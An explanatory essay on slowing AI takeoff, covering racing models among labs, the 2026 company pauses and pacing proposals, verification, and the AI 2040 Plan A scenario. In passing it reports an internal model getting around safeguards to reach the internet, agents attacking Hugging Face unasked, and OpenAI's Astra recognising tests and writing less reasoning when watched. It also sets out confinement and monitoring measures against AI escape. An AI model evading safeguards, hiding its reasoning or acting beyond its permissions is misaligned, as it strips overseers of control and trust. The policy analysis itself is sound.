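The arrival formula also shows how drastic the common rule is. When *T* is 69 months, 2^(*T*/12) is about 53.8. Subtracting 1, dividing by 1.83 and squaring the result gives roughly 830. The research share is therefore 50 percent divided by 830, or about 0.06 percent, which means more than 1,600 chips would be doing something else for every one working on capability.

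Progress continues because total computing power grows almost 2,900-fold over those 69 months, but most of the progress comes near the end. By Gan's equations, the labs would be less than 6 percent of the way to TED-AI after three years and halfway there after about 64 months. The second half would take less than five months, compared with about three in the race, so nearly all the extra time comes before the most dangerous stage.

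The AI Futures Project argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that limiting research to a constant percentage of computing power has a serious drawback, because a month near the end of takeoff is worth more than a month near the start. A rule that tightened as capabilities grew might therefore achieve more with a shorter delay. Gan doesn't test such a rule, because each lab in his model chooses one research share and keeps it throughout.

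### When one laboratory holds back

If one lab alone adopts the common rule's research share, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve. If the lab makes a milder cut, to a research share of 10 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 68 percent.

When one lab slows down, its rivals may slow down too, or they may speed up. In Gan's model, if one of three labs slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what a surviving lab is worth without it, and speed up if the prize is worth less than that. His main example is exactly at this threshold, where a slight slowdown by one lab has almost no effect on the others.

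The table below uses Gan's payoff formula to compare a lab's expected payoff in four situations. A lab that survives without the prize gets a payoff of 1 before discounting, and the prize adds 3.

| Situation | Chance that catastrophe is avoided | This lab's chance of the prize | Expected value to this lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three follow the common rule | 94% | 33% | 1.59 |
| Only this lab races | 61% | 96% | 2.24 |
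| All three race | 25% | 33% | 0.48 |
| Only this lab holds back | 43% | 1% | 0.38 |

All three labs do more than three times as well under the common rule as in a race. But a lab gains by racing while the others hold back, and loses by holding back while they race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute the same order of payoffs to supporters of racing between countries. A voluntary pledge to slow down would therefore be unstable. An agreement such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers safety controls and audits, wouldn't slow the race in this model because it leaves each lab free to choose its research share.

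### If every laboratory published everything

If every lab published its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the same pace they would choose under a common rule. No lab could get ahead, so speed would no longer help it win the prize. Each lab's research would also advance all three labs. The benefit of earlier profits and the added danger would then be in the same proportion for one lab as for the whole industry.

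Real openness would fall short of this. A lab might publish its findings a few months late, which would give it a head start, and it might keep its best research private. Foreign developers could use the findings too. Gan also takes catastrophe to mean AI escaping its developers' control, so the calculation leaves out the danger that someone would use published methods to cause harm.

### When rivals can see and respond

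Real companies can change speed when a competitor does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can do this at any moment. In the model, a safety threshold rises at a steady speed, and disaster becomes possible when the more advanced company goes above it. A disaster ends both companies' profits.

Let *α* be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *g* the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the companies' top speed. There are three possibilities:

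- if the danger from racing is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the companies race;
- if it is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, they may settle into either racing or pacing;
- if it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and permanent racing isn't.

The lower limit is the extra profit growth the companies would get if both raced instead of both pacing. The upper limit is the growth that one company gives up by pacing while its rival races. If *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

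Between the limits, both companies would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the danger is 0.9 and the leader slows down until its rival catches up. Slowing down is worthwhile if both then keep pacing. If the rival races whatever happens, the leader gets 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing, a small difference but enough to keep both companies racing. The same companies could pace indefinitely if each expected the other to start racing again after any breach.

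Pacing also has to begin before capabilities are far above the safety threshold. After that point, the leader does better by continuing to race than by waiting for safety to catch up.

Secrecy makes cooperation harder because a company that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a lead before its rival responds. Between the two limits, pacing may therefore survive only if that delay is short. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could reveal a breach sooner. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases risk, but in their model teams choose a level of safety once and can't punish anyone for cheating. Information helps here because each company can respond to what it sees.

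Whether rivals stop depends on trust as well as transparency. *Racing to Ruin* models two companies whose decisions to stop are permanent. They race until disaster if each thinks the other is too likely to be a company that never stops. With a moderate amount of trust, somewhat better monitoring can prevent an early stop, because each company would rather see its rival stop first. Much faster monitoring makes an early stop possible again.

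### Changing the assumptions

Gan's most important numbers are judgements taken from an illustration in *How to pace the US frontier*. They are the 18-month takeoff, the 75 percent risk, the three companies, and the estimate that regulation could reduce the risk to about 40 percent, which Gan uses to set how quickly safety research works. The AI Futures Project gave these figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment.

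Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, and then calculates how strongly the prize must reward speed to make them do so. The model therefore can't be evidence that real labs race this fast.

The table shows how the results change with some of the inputs. In the rows with a different takeoff length, the labs may choose a research share other than 50 percent.

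| Change | Racing labs | Common rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months, 75% risk | 69 months, 6% risk |
| Risk at full speed is 25% | 18 months, 25% risk | about 48 months, 4% risk |
| Takeoff at 50% research lasts 9 months | 7 months, 77% risk | 63 months, 10% risk |
| Takeoff at 50% research lasts 36 months | 39 months, 66% risk | 84 months, 4% risk |
| A head start helps half as much | 29 months, 49% risk | 69 months, 6% risk |
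| Two labs instead of three | 28 months, 53% risk | 69 months, 6% risk |

In the lower-risk case, the prize accounts for 44 percent of the gap on average, down from 65 percent. A racing lab would accept another month of delay if it cut the hazard by at least 1.7 percent, which is still about seven times the minimum under the common rule.

The risk could be lower still, since surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although these aren't forecasts for a takeoff at full speed. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, labs would put more than half their computing power into research even without a prize for speed. Together, the labs would accept up to 0.25 percentage points of added risk to save a month. If the risk at full speed is 10 percent, the last month they save by racing adds 0.63 points, so together they would still prefer to slow down. If it is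 5 percent, that month adds 0.31 points, which is only slightly more than they would accept.

The case for the common rule depends most on how well safety research works. If the labs learned nothing from it, delay would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down.

Gan sets the rate of learning so that a 12-month pause reduces the risk from 75 to 40 percent, then assumes that learning continues at the same rate for nearly six years. By the end, safety knowledge has reduced the danger at any given level of capability about 380-fold, compared with fivefold by the end of the race. For most of that time, though, the labs would be studying systems only slightly more capable than the Automated Coder. If safety research depends on having more advanced systems to study, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected, the 6 percent figure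 is probably too optimistic. But the labs would also have far more computing power for safety research by the end, and Gan assumes this doesn't speed up learning.

Gan counts danger only until the labs reach TED-AI, assuming that a system still under control could help align its successors. If the danger from merely having the finished system continued for one more month, the chance of catastrophe in that month under Gan's equations would be about 44 percent after a race, compared with less than 1 percent after the 69-month takeoff. Ending the count at TED-AI therefore makes racing look safer than it would if the danger continued.

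The labs in Gan's model count a catastrophe only as the loss of their own future profits. The case for slowing down would be stronger if they also counted other people's lives, and weaker if they counted what customers lose by waiting for better AI. Bostrom's figure of one death a year for every 40 people works out to about 0.2 percent a month. Including those deaths as a harm of waiting would nearly double the common rule's minimum of 0.25 percent, but the result would still be far below the 8.3 percent that a racing lab requires.

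A common rule for American companies wouldn't bind Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, so the version of the rule that adds at most 12 months better reflects what the United States could do alone. That version would lower the risk to 47 percent, achieving about 40 percent of the reduction from the unrestricted rule.

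In every case in the table, racing labs go faster and take more risk than they would choose together. The exact length of the best takeoff and the relative importance of the prize are much less certain. The conclusion also holds only if the danger is great enough to make slowing down worthwhile. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, when the danger is below the lower limit, both companies make more money if both race than if both pace, so an agreement to slow down would have to come from someone who considers more than the companies' profits.

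## Whether governments and companies can set the pace

All three laboratories in Gan's model would gain from a common rule, but somebody would have to be able to set one and enforce it. Choosing a slow takeoff would require four things:

- governments can identify every developer near the frontier;
- they can measure a limit on speed and check that developers keep to it;
- rivals at home and abroad accept the limit;
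- the limit outlasts changes of government and shifts in companies' interests.

In the second half of 2026, the heads of several companies asked for a slower pace and two of those companies briefly held back, which provides some evidence about all four.

### The proposals of 2026

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter, which later reached 1,386 signatures, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the tools were meant for use if a slowdown became necessary, so people could sign without agreeing that it already was. In *23 low-regret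 recommendations for AI policy*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, found support for the letter's claim that AI research is rapidly becoming automated, but thought it less clear how much this would speed up AI progress.

Amodei, who had signed the letter, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he wrote that two things had changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangerous ones. Now he wanted "an extra year or two" and proposed three steps:

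- every frontier company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult;
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

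Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

The government's response was weaker. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

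After METR's November report on Anthropic, some researchers asked for more than pacing. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, wanted a pause or a substantial slowdown, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

On 30 November Amodei rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed legislation instead in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists the proposal's five principles: risk assessments, independent audits, embedded evaluators, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build its successor, and a regulator that can block models that pass certain capability thresholds without adequate safeguards. Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president,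 Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become.

### What the companies actually held back

| Company | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its biggest training run | A few weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | No length given |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January |
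| Anthropic, November | Use of a new frontier model in research on future capabilities | 14 days after training |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until it is better at flagging misuse |

OpenAI restarted the August run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the September pause followed an incident in which an internal model got around its safeguards to reach the internet.

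Anthropic used its delay to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. But smaller-scale research continued, and UA.News predicts in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) that this will offset part of the delay. Anthropic had also released new frontier models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, earlier in November.

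These episodes show that a company can stop a training run and restart it without collapsing. But the pauses were much shorter than the year or two Amodei wants, and each company chose its own timing.

### Identifying the developers

This is the easiest condition to meet now. Training a frontier model takes very large clusters of chips, and about nine American and Chinese companies are within roughly a year of the frontier.

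If a government limited AI capabilities for several years, more developers would become able to reach the limit, because better methods would let them do so with fewer chips. The government could probably name all of these developers in 2027, but it would have more trouble doing so in 2032.

### Measuring a limit

Computing power is the most obvious thing to limit, since officials can count chips. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, compares this to rationing a car's fuel, which stops working when engineers build a more efficient engine. Suppose a government had capped training runs at the size of Grok 4's in July 2025. By the following January, a company with methods as efficient as those behind Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 could have used 80 times the computation it needed to match Grok 4 and still stayed under the cap.

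OpenAI would rather limit capability directly. In *People must remain in control of the future*, it suggests measuring capability by perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. OpenAI has begun publishing its own figures. Companies' figures would be comparable only if they all used the same text and none had trained on it. Perplexity is also a poor guide to what a model can do after further training turns it into an agent.

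Capability thresholds can also work as checkpoints. Rodriguez compares them to building a skyscraper, where the company has to prove the structure is sound before it adds more floors. Development then slows only until the problem is fixed. But this requires someone who can tell when a model is safe. When outside testers examined OpenAI's Astra, it recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. According to Rodriguez, the testers said they could not judge Astra's safety, but the company still released it. Checkpoints may also come too late, because a model that fails one already exists and someone could steal it.

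Amodei's waiting period, which he compares to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, avoids most of these problems because it requires only a date and a record of which models are doing research. But it may not slow AI progress much. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay it by 37 days. The delays are short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

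A simplified calculation shows why. If each new model takes longer to build than the waiting period, then

delay per model = waiting period × (1 − old research speed ÷ new research speed).

If a new model makes research 25 percent faster, waiting 60 days to use it delays research by 12 days. If it makes research twice as fast, the delay is 30 days. The rule therefore delays research most when each model is far better than the last, as it should. Still, a total delay of 126 days is only about a third of a year, and if the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a 90-day wait would bring the total to only about six months. The rest of Amodei's extra year or two would have to come from thresholds that a regulator was willing to enforce.

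### Checking that companies comply

Amodei's embedded evaluators have a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic showed that outsiders can learn a good deal about a company's pace when the company gives them access.

Giving evaluators access has proved harder than promising it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says Anthropic and OpenAI haven't given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect intellectual property. He also doubts that audits would constrain companies much. Anthropic already has one framework for complying with California's AI law and a separate one that governs what it actually does, and he expects other companies could satisfy a badly written rule the same way.

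No foreign government has yet accepted checks like these on its developers, and no American government has required them. There is some evidence that companies can be verified, but almost all of it comes from companies that were willing.

### Whether rivals would accept it

The letter's signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which agrees with the models of racing. OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, and says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Rodriguez points out that in 2025 OpenAI had reserved the right to relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

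Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The releases show that endorsements in September hadn't produced a common pace by November. They don't prove that Google took advantage of the others' restraint, since it may have planned them long before.

Companies are also likely to lose more by holding back in the future. Rodriguez explains that a company that pauses for a month now loses about a month of its lead, but it could lose several months' worth once AI does all the research. The pauses of 2026 came while companies still had fairly little to lose by holding back.

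China is the harder case. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, Reuters reported. The channel could prevent a misunderstanding during a crisis, and it gives officials practice at talking about AI, but it doesn't limit anyone's training runs.

The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could begin alone and try to extend its rules abroad later. Chinese developers would then have weaker American models to distil and fewer good methods to steal, so China would slow down somewhat too. Going by ChinaTalk's estimate of how much China relies on American work, this could give the United States several extra months, but not several years.

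Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that bound every relevant country. Amodei's worry that authoritarian states might build AI first applies only to a pause that some of them ignore. His other two reasons, that AI has great benefits and that developers can build it safely, would count against even a universal pause. If those are his real reasons, better ways to verify compliance wouldn't change his mind.

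### Whether a limit would last

Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News). His administration worries most about losing the US lead over China. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) counts the White House's attitude among the main obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

By late July, the US government had already suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Nolan. The government can evidently hold up a release, but this does little to slow takeoff because the company can still use the model in its own research.

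Congress may become more favourable to limits on AI. Democrats take control of it in January 2027, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Trump could still veto a bill, and an override would take two thirds of both chambers, so a binding federal limit before 2029 would need either his agreement or many Republican votes.

Rodriguez says two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast. That makes such a coalition possible, but people who agree on this may want very different laws. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), while Amodei wants to keep building.

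State laws could survive a hostile administration, as long as Congress doesn't override them. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz agrees.

Whether a company keeps its promises depends on its owners as well as its chief executive. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November. It had repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, but shareholders may be less patient if a six-week delay becomes a two-year one. A law that applied to every company would relieve some of the pressure from shareholders, because they couldn't move their money to a faster competitor.

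### The claim that an explosion can't be prevented

The economics writer Noah Smith argues on his blog, Noahpinion, that pacing would achieve very little against an intelligence explosion. If one is possible, he thinks AI will eventually reach the threshold that sets it off. Halving the rate of progress might delay it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt could prevent it, and Smith doesn't believe one is achievable. He quotes the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that automation gives such a large advantage that banning it only ensures someone else gets it first. Smith also expects safety research to fall behind as soon as the explosion begins.

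Two extra years of safety research could still matter a lot, depending on when they come. At the rates Bostrom assumes, they would remove about 10 percent of the risk if they came before AGI, but about half if they began when AGI arrived. Smith's objection is therefore strong against a policy that slows the approach to AGI and then lets research run at full speed. It is weaker against a limit on the feedback loop itself, because the limit would still apply during the period when he expects safety research to fall behind.

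Smith thinks people could slow AI progress if they were scared enough, and that pacing might help safety research keep up if progress stayed steady. His fatalism depends on an intelligence explosion being both possible and too fast to restrain, which the evidence from Anthropic hasn't established.

### The charge that slowing down helps the leaders

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that regulating frontier laboratories would let the existing leaders write the rules and shut out everyone else, because they can afford large legal teams. He also asks who would control the officials with the power to switch an AI off.

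PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* adds a financial motive for slowing down. Maya Mikhailov, who runs the AI company Savvi AI, points out that training a new model costs billions of dollars while most business customers don't use the best existing ones. The laboratories could make more money by selling what they already have. A slowdown might also bring regulation of the open-weight and Chinese models that undercut their prices.

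Amodei has said that Anthropic never advocated a ban on open-weight models, according to Simon Willison's weblog. But he also wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which would hurt some of the same cheaper competitors as a ban would. It is reasonable to suspect AI company leaders of self-interest, even if they seem sincere.

But the effect of a rule depends on how legislators write it. A limit on the most capable models holds back the leader first and gives followers time to catch up. An expensive licence required of every developer would instead hold back the followers and help the leader stay ahead. Legislators could answer much of Le Pogam's objection by applying the rules only above a high capability threshold and having someone other than the leading companies set that threshold.

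His worry about the regulator is harder to answer. Chris Selland, a lecturer in entrepreneurship quoted by PYMNTS, prefers a body that the industry funds and runs itself, like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. That would keep officials from controlling the pace of AI development, but it would let the companies set it themselves.

### Slowing the frontier without slowing use

Slowing down AI would not require switching off ChatGPT, though many people imagine it would. Rodriguez explains that developers could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and everyone could keep using the current ones, which she thinks could still transform science and medicine. Mikhailov likewise expects businesses to keep adopting AI whether or not newer models appear.

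A slowdown would do less harm than it might seem to, because doctors and scientists could use existing AI systems to prevent some of the deaths that Bostrom attributes to delay. Preventing others would require superintelligence.

Slowing the development of frontier models also would not stop the harm that existing systems do. Ben Colman, whose company Reality Defender detects AI-generated fraud, told PYMNTS that autonomous agents already file insurance claims, forge the paperwork and pass voice checks on the follow-up call. Banks would need better defences against this even if nobody trained another model.

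Restricting public use would do little to slow a takeoff, because companies can use new models for AI research before releasing them. This is why Amodei's waiting period covers use inside the laboratory.

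## AI 2040: Plan A, a slow takeoff worked out in detail

Amodei wanted an extra year or two before superintelligence. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a plan for gaining ten years. It is written as a year-by-year history of an imagined slow takeoff, with more than a dozen supplements on how each part would work. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists its authors as Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. They offer the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast. In their story, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

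Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario assumes the American government makes only good decisions, while everyone else behaves realistically and cheats when it benefits them. So the scenario mainly tests whether the plan could work if the United States wanted it to.

### The race and the deal

In 2027 and 2028 the imagined world looks much like the real one. AI agents do more of the work in software and other professions, but people still have to manage them. AI companies grow richer, workers begin to feel the effects, and AI becomes the main issue in the 2028 presidential election. In the interview 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo describes five options for the new president:

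- Plan D, the default, is to race China through the intelligence explosion;
- Plan C is to spend America's lead on safety, which allows a delay of a few months;
- Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI to Plan C;
- Plan A is a verified agreement with China to slow down;
- Plan S is to shut AI development down.

AI 2040 briefly sketches Plans B, C and D, in which talks with China fail because the United States won't let China check American compliance. Under Plan A, the president accepts inspections. China agrees because it has similar fears about AI and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would leave it better off.

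The 2029 agreement begins with a temporary halt to AI development while the two governments work out where the chips are. New chips are easy to track because only a few companies design them and only a few factories can make them. Most existing chips are in data centres the size of small cities, and inspectors can trace many of the others through sales records. "AI 2040: Plan A" estimates that this would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips.

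Both countries then move their chips to licensed sites, where the other side's auditors can watch how companies use them. The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet, but Alexander thinks engineers could build it in a year or two. According to 80,000 Hours, the first batch would cost less than $10 billion, and the equipment would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre.

Algorism's *What Plan A Cannot Verify* says the plan's great strength is that none of this requires good faith. Other work on verification supports the focus on chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to check, since frontier AI needs it. Harack's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also describes workable ways to verify an agreement, but expects severe political resistance to detailed rules for mobile devices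 such as weapons. Such resistance could become a problem for Plan A in the 2030s, when the governments also have to inspect each other's robots.

### Open research, more chips

By 2030 the inspectors are ready, and development resumes under a capability limit that both governments raise together. Companies have to publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques, but their finished models and their customers' conversations stay private.

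Publishing should help safety researchers and make it harder for a company or government to give a model secret loyalties. It also lets developers in other countries catch up, so that no single company controls the best AI. It should slow research as well, because a company has less reason to pay for a discovery that its competitors will immediately get. Full openness also slowed the race in Gan's model. But one reader of the scenario reported that Dean accepted in a podcast that most of the slowdown in research would have to come from regulators.

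"AI 2040: Plan A" calls for progress to come mainly from more chips instead of better methods, because inspectors can count chips and a secret project can't copy them from a published paper.

An episode set in 2031 shows how the system would work. A Chinese company finds a promising way to build AI that keeps learning after its release. This would be very valuable, but regulators' safety checks rely on a model staying the same after testing. Because the research is public, experts around the world quickly start arguing about it. Chinese regulators think it is fine, and American ones want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban that also applies to the United States.

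Relying on chips creates its own danger. Kokotajlo expects that after some years under the deal, the world could have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as when the deal began. If the deal then broke down, a renewed race would go much faster. AI 2040 therefore proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's new chips. A country could give its rival a remote kill switch, or build its new data centres in a third country. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's machines without attacking the other's homeland.

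"AI 2040: Plan A" calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It resembles MAIM, the standoff that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described, but under Plan A the two countries deliberately make themselves vulnerable, so that whichever one breaks the deal loses the chips it would need to benefit from breaking it. Hendrycks complained that the scenario didn't cite MAIM, and the AI 2040 team agreed to add a citation.

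### How slow is "slow"?

| Period | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 62 percent of adults have jobs |
| 2032–33 | The economy grows by about 85 percent in a year |
| 2033 | A citizens' dividend begins at $25,000 per person a year |
| 2035 | The dividend reaches $1.6 million |
| 2036–37 | 8 percent of Americans have jobs |
| The 2030s as a whole | World output grows about 200-fold |

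A 200-fold increase in ten years means average growth of about 70 percent a year. At 3 percent a year, the same increase would take about 180 years. Governments hold growth to one doubling a year by limiting total computing power and letting companies trade permits to use it. The proceeds pay for the dividend. The limit also keeps the United States and China level. Alexander points out that if the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, the ratio of the American economy to China's would increase ninefold within a decade.

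The dividend figures are hard to take literally. The dividend rises 64-fold in two years, from $25,000 to $1.6 million, while the limit lets the whole economy grow only fourfold. Either the dividend takes up a much larger share of output, or the dollar amounts depend heavily on how AI 2040 adjusts them for collapsing prices. Alexander says the dividend rises with the production of computing power, which may explain some of the difference.

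This takeoff is slow in calendar time, with about five years between AI at the level of top experts and superintelligence. It probably also passes Christiano's test, which requires world output to double over four years before it doubles in one. If output grows by 85 percent in 2032–33 and doubles the following year, total growth of only 8 percent over the three years before 2032–33 is enough to pass.

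Many critics think the economy would change much more slowly. Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan, doubts that AI will spread through the economy so quickly. A reader with industrial experience expects permits, raw materials and specialised skills to hold back robot factories for years. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz says slower growth wouldn't change the main recommendations. That seems right for the limits on AI development but not for the dividend. If AI took over office work on schedule and factories took ten years longer, people would lose their wages before there was enough new wealth to make up for the loss.

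### The pause at expert level

In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising the limit. By then AI has passed top human experts and reached TED-AI. These systems aren't necessarily aligned, so the case for safety at first depends on keeping them confined:

- data centres have such slow outside connections that copying a model out would take decades;
- AI systems from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to people;
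- teams of people and AI keep attacking the defences to find weaknesses;
- developers keep the AI's written reasoning readable, since they are no longer under pressure to give it up for speed.

Meanwhile, the AI systems work on alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that people alone could solve it in ten years, but he thinks a billion AI researchers might solve it in a few. Thinking 100 times as fast as people, they would do the equivalent of 100 billion researcher-years each year. Progress wouldn't increase in proportion, because many important experiments would have to wait for computing power or earlier results. If alignment remains unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely.

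In 2040 people are confident enough to give AI the final say over a few dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons. Governments still make ordinary policy. The AI systems begin building superintelligence soon afterwards, though Alexander says this timing is for the sake of the story and that they should take until 2100 if they need to. Ngo and Mowshowitz would prefer a slower handover than the one in the scenario, and so would its authors.

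One reader thought people would lose control long before then, because millions of digital geniuses would not stay within the limits people set. AI 2040 proposes stopping at a lower level if confinement doesn't work at this one. But regulators would have to discover in time that confinement wasn't working, and outside testers had the same difficulty with OpenAI's Astra. Stopping lower would also leave weaker AI to do the alignment research.

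### What the authors expect

*AI 2040* describes a plan that its authors think governments probably won't follow. According to 80,000 Hours, they put the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that individual authors' estimates range from 3 to 15 percent. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026) reports that the group considers Plan D the most likely path, at 25 to 50 percent.

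Even if governments adopt Plan A, Kokotajlo puts the chance of a total catastrophe at about 15 percent. He compares it to Russian roulette, where one bullet in a six-shot revolver gives a 17 percent risk. Given the 5 to 20 percent range for adoption, the chance that Plan A happens and avoids catastrophe is between about 4 and 17 percent.

That may still be enough to make the plan worth working for. Kokotajlo thinks AI is more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions. If that risk is 50 percent in a race and 15 percent under Plan A, each percentage point of probability shifted from the race to Plan A lowers the total risk by 0.35 points.

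### If the deal collapses

Friedman reports that the authors see about a 48 percent chance that the deal collapses or is seriously impaired within ten years. Alexander mentions two discouraging precedents. In 2023, Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

A 48 percent chance that the deal fails is hard to reconcile with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe unless most failures turn out fairly well. If every failure returned the world to a race with a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, failures alone would lead to catastrophe 24 percent of the time. The 15 percent figure could still be right, because some failures would only weaken the deal and others would come after years of useful alignment research. But it also depends on the two sides being able to destroy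 the extra chips.

Tom Davidson calls these chips "dry tinder". According to *Additional research for Plan A*, the project's list of open problems, his criticism is that the plan creates a great deal of computing power that companies can't use for capability research but could quickly redirect to it if the rules broke down. In Greenblatt's model of software progress, if AI does all the research, ten times as many chips can supply ten times the labour and ten times the experiments, making research ten times as fast. Ignoring other delays, a year's progress at the 2029 rate would then take about five weeks.

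Leaders might also hesitate to destroy the chips, or destroy them for the wrong reasons. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* compares the arrangement with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar can show that missiles are coming. There is no equally clear sign of a forbidden intelligence explosion, and experts would probably disagree about whether one had begun. A country that depended less on AI than its rival might trigger the destruction to gain an economic advantage.

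The same essay argues that the 2031 dispute shows the deal lacks a procedure for deciding what to forbid, even though it has detailed methods for detecting what companies do and destroying their chips. Without such a procedure, every serious disagreement could become a crisis between presidents. One of the scenario's authors replied that they had considered adding more structure and would welcome a better proposal, but thought even this loose arrangement would improve on today's race.

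I find the criticism persuasive, because neither government would have good reason to make its economy vulnerable to the other until they had a way to settle disputes. Bayesian Investor discusses the hope that AI could eventually enforce promises between states that don't trust each other, but expects AI to be too weak at this when Plan A needs it.

### Hidden projects and cheaper methods

Chips that inspectors don't find are another risk. AI 2040 estimates that China could secretly divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power if it began a year before the deal. In one branch of the story, a hidden Chinese project has the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, out of about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. With so few chips, it doesn't reach TED-AI until about 2043.

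One Plan A author estimated a roughly 10 percent chance that a hidden project would reach TED-AI undetected before 2040, assuming the project had about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal.
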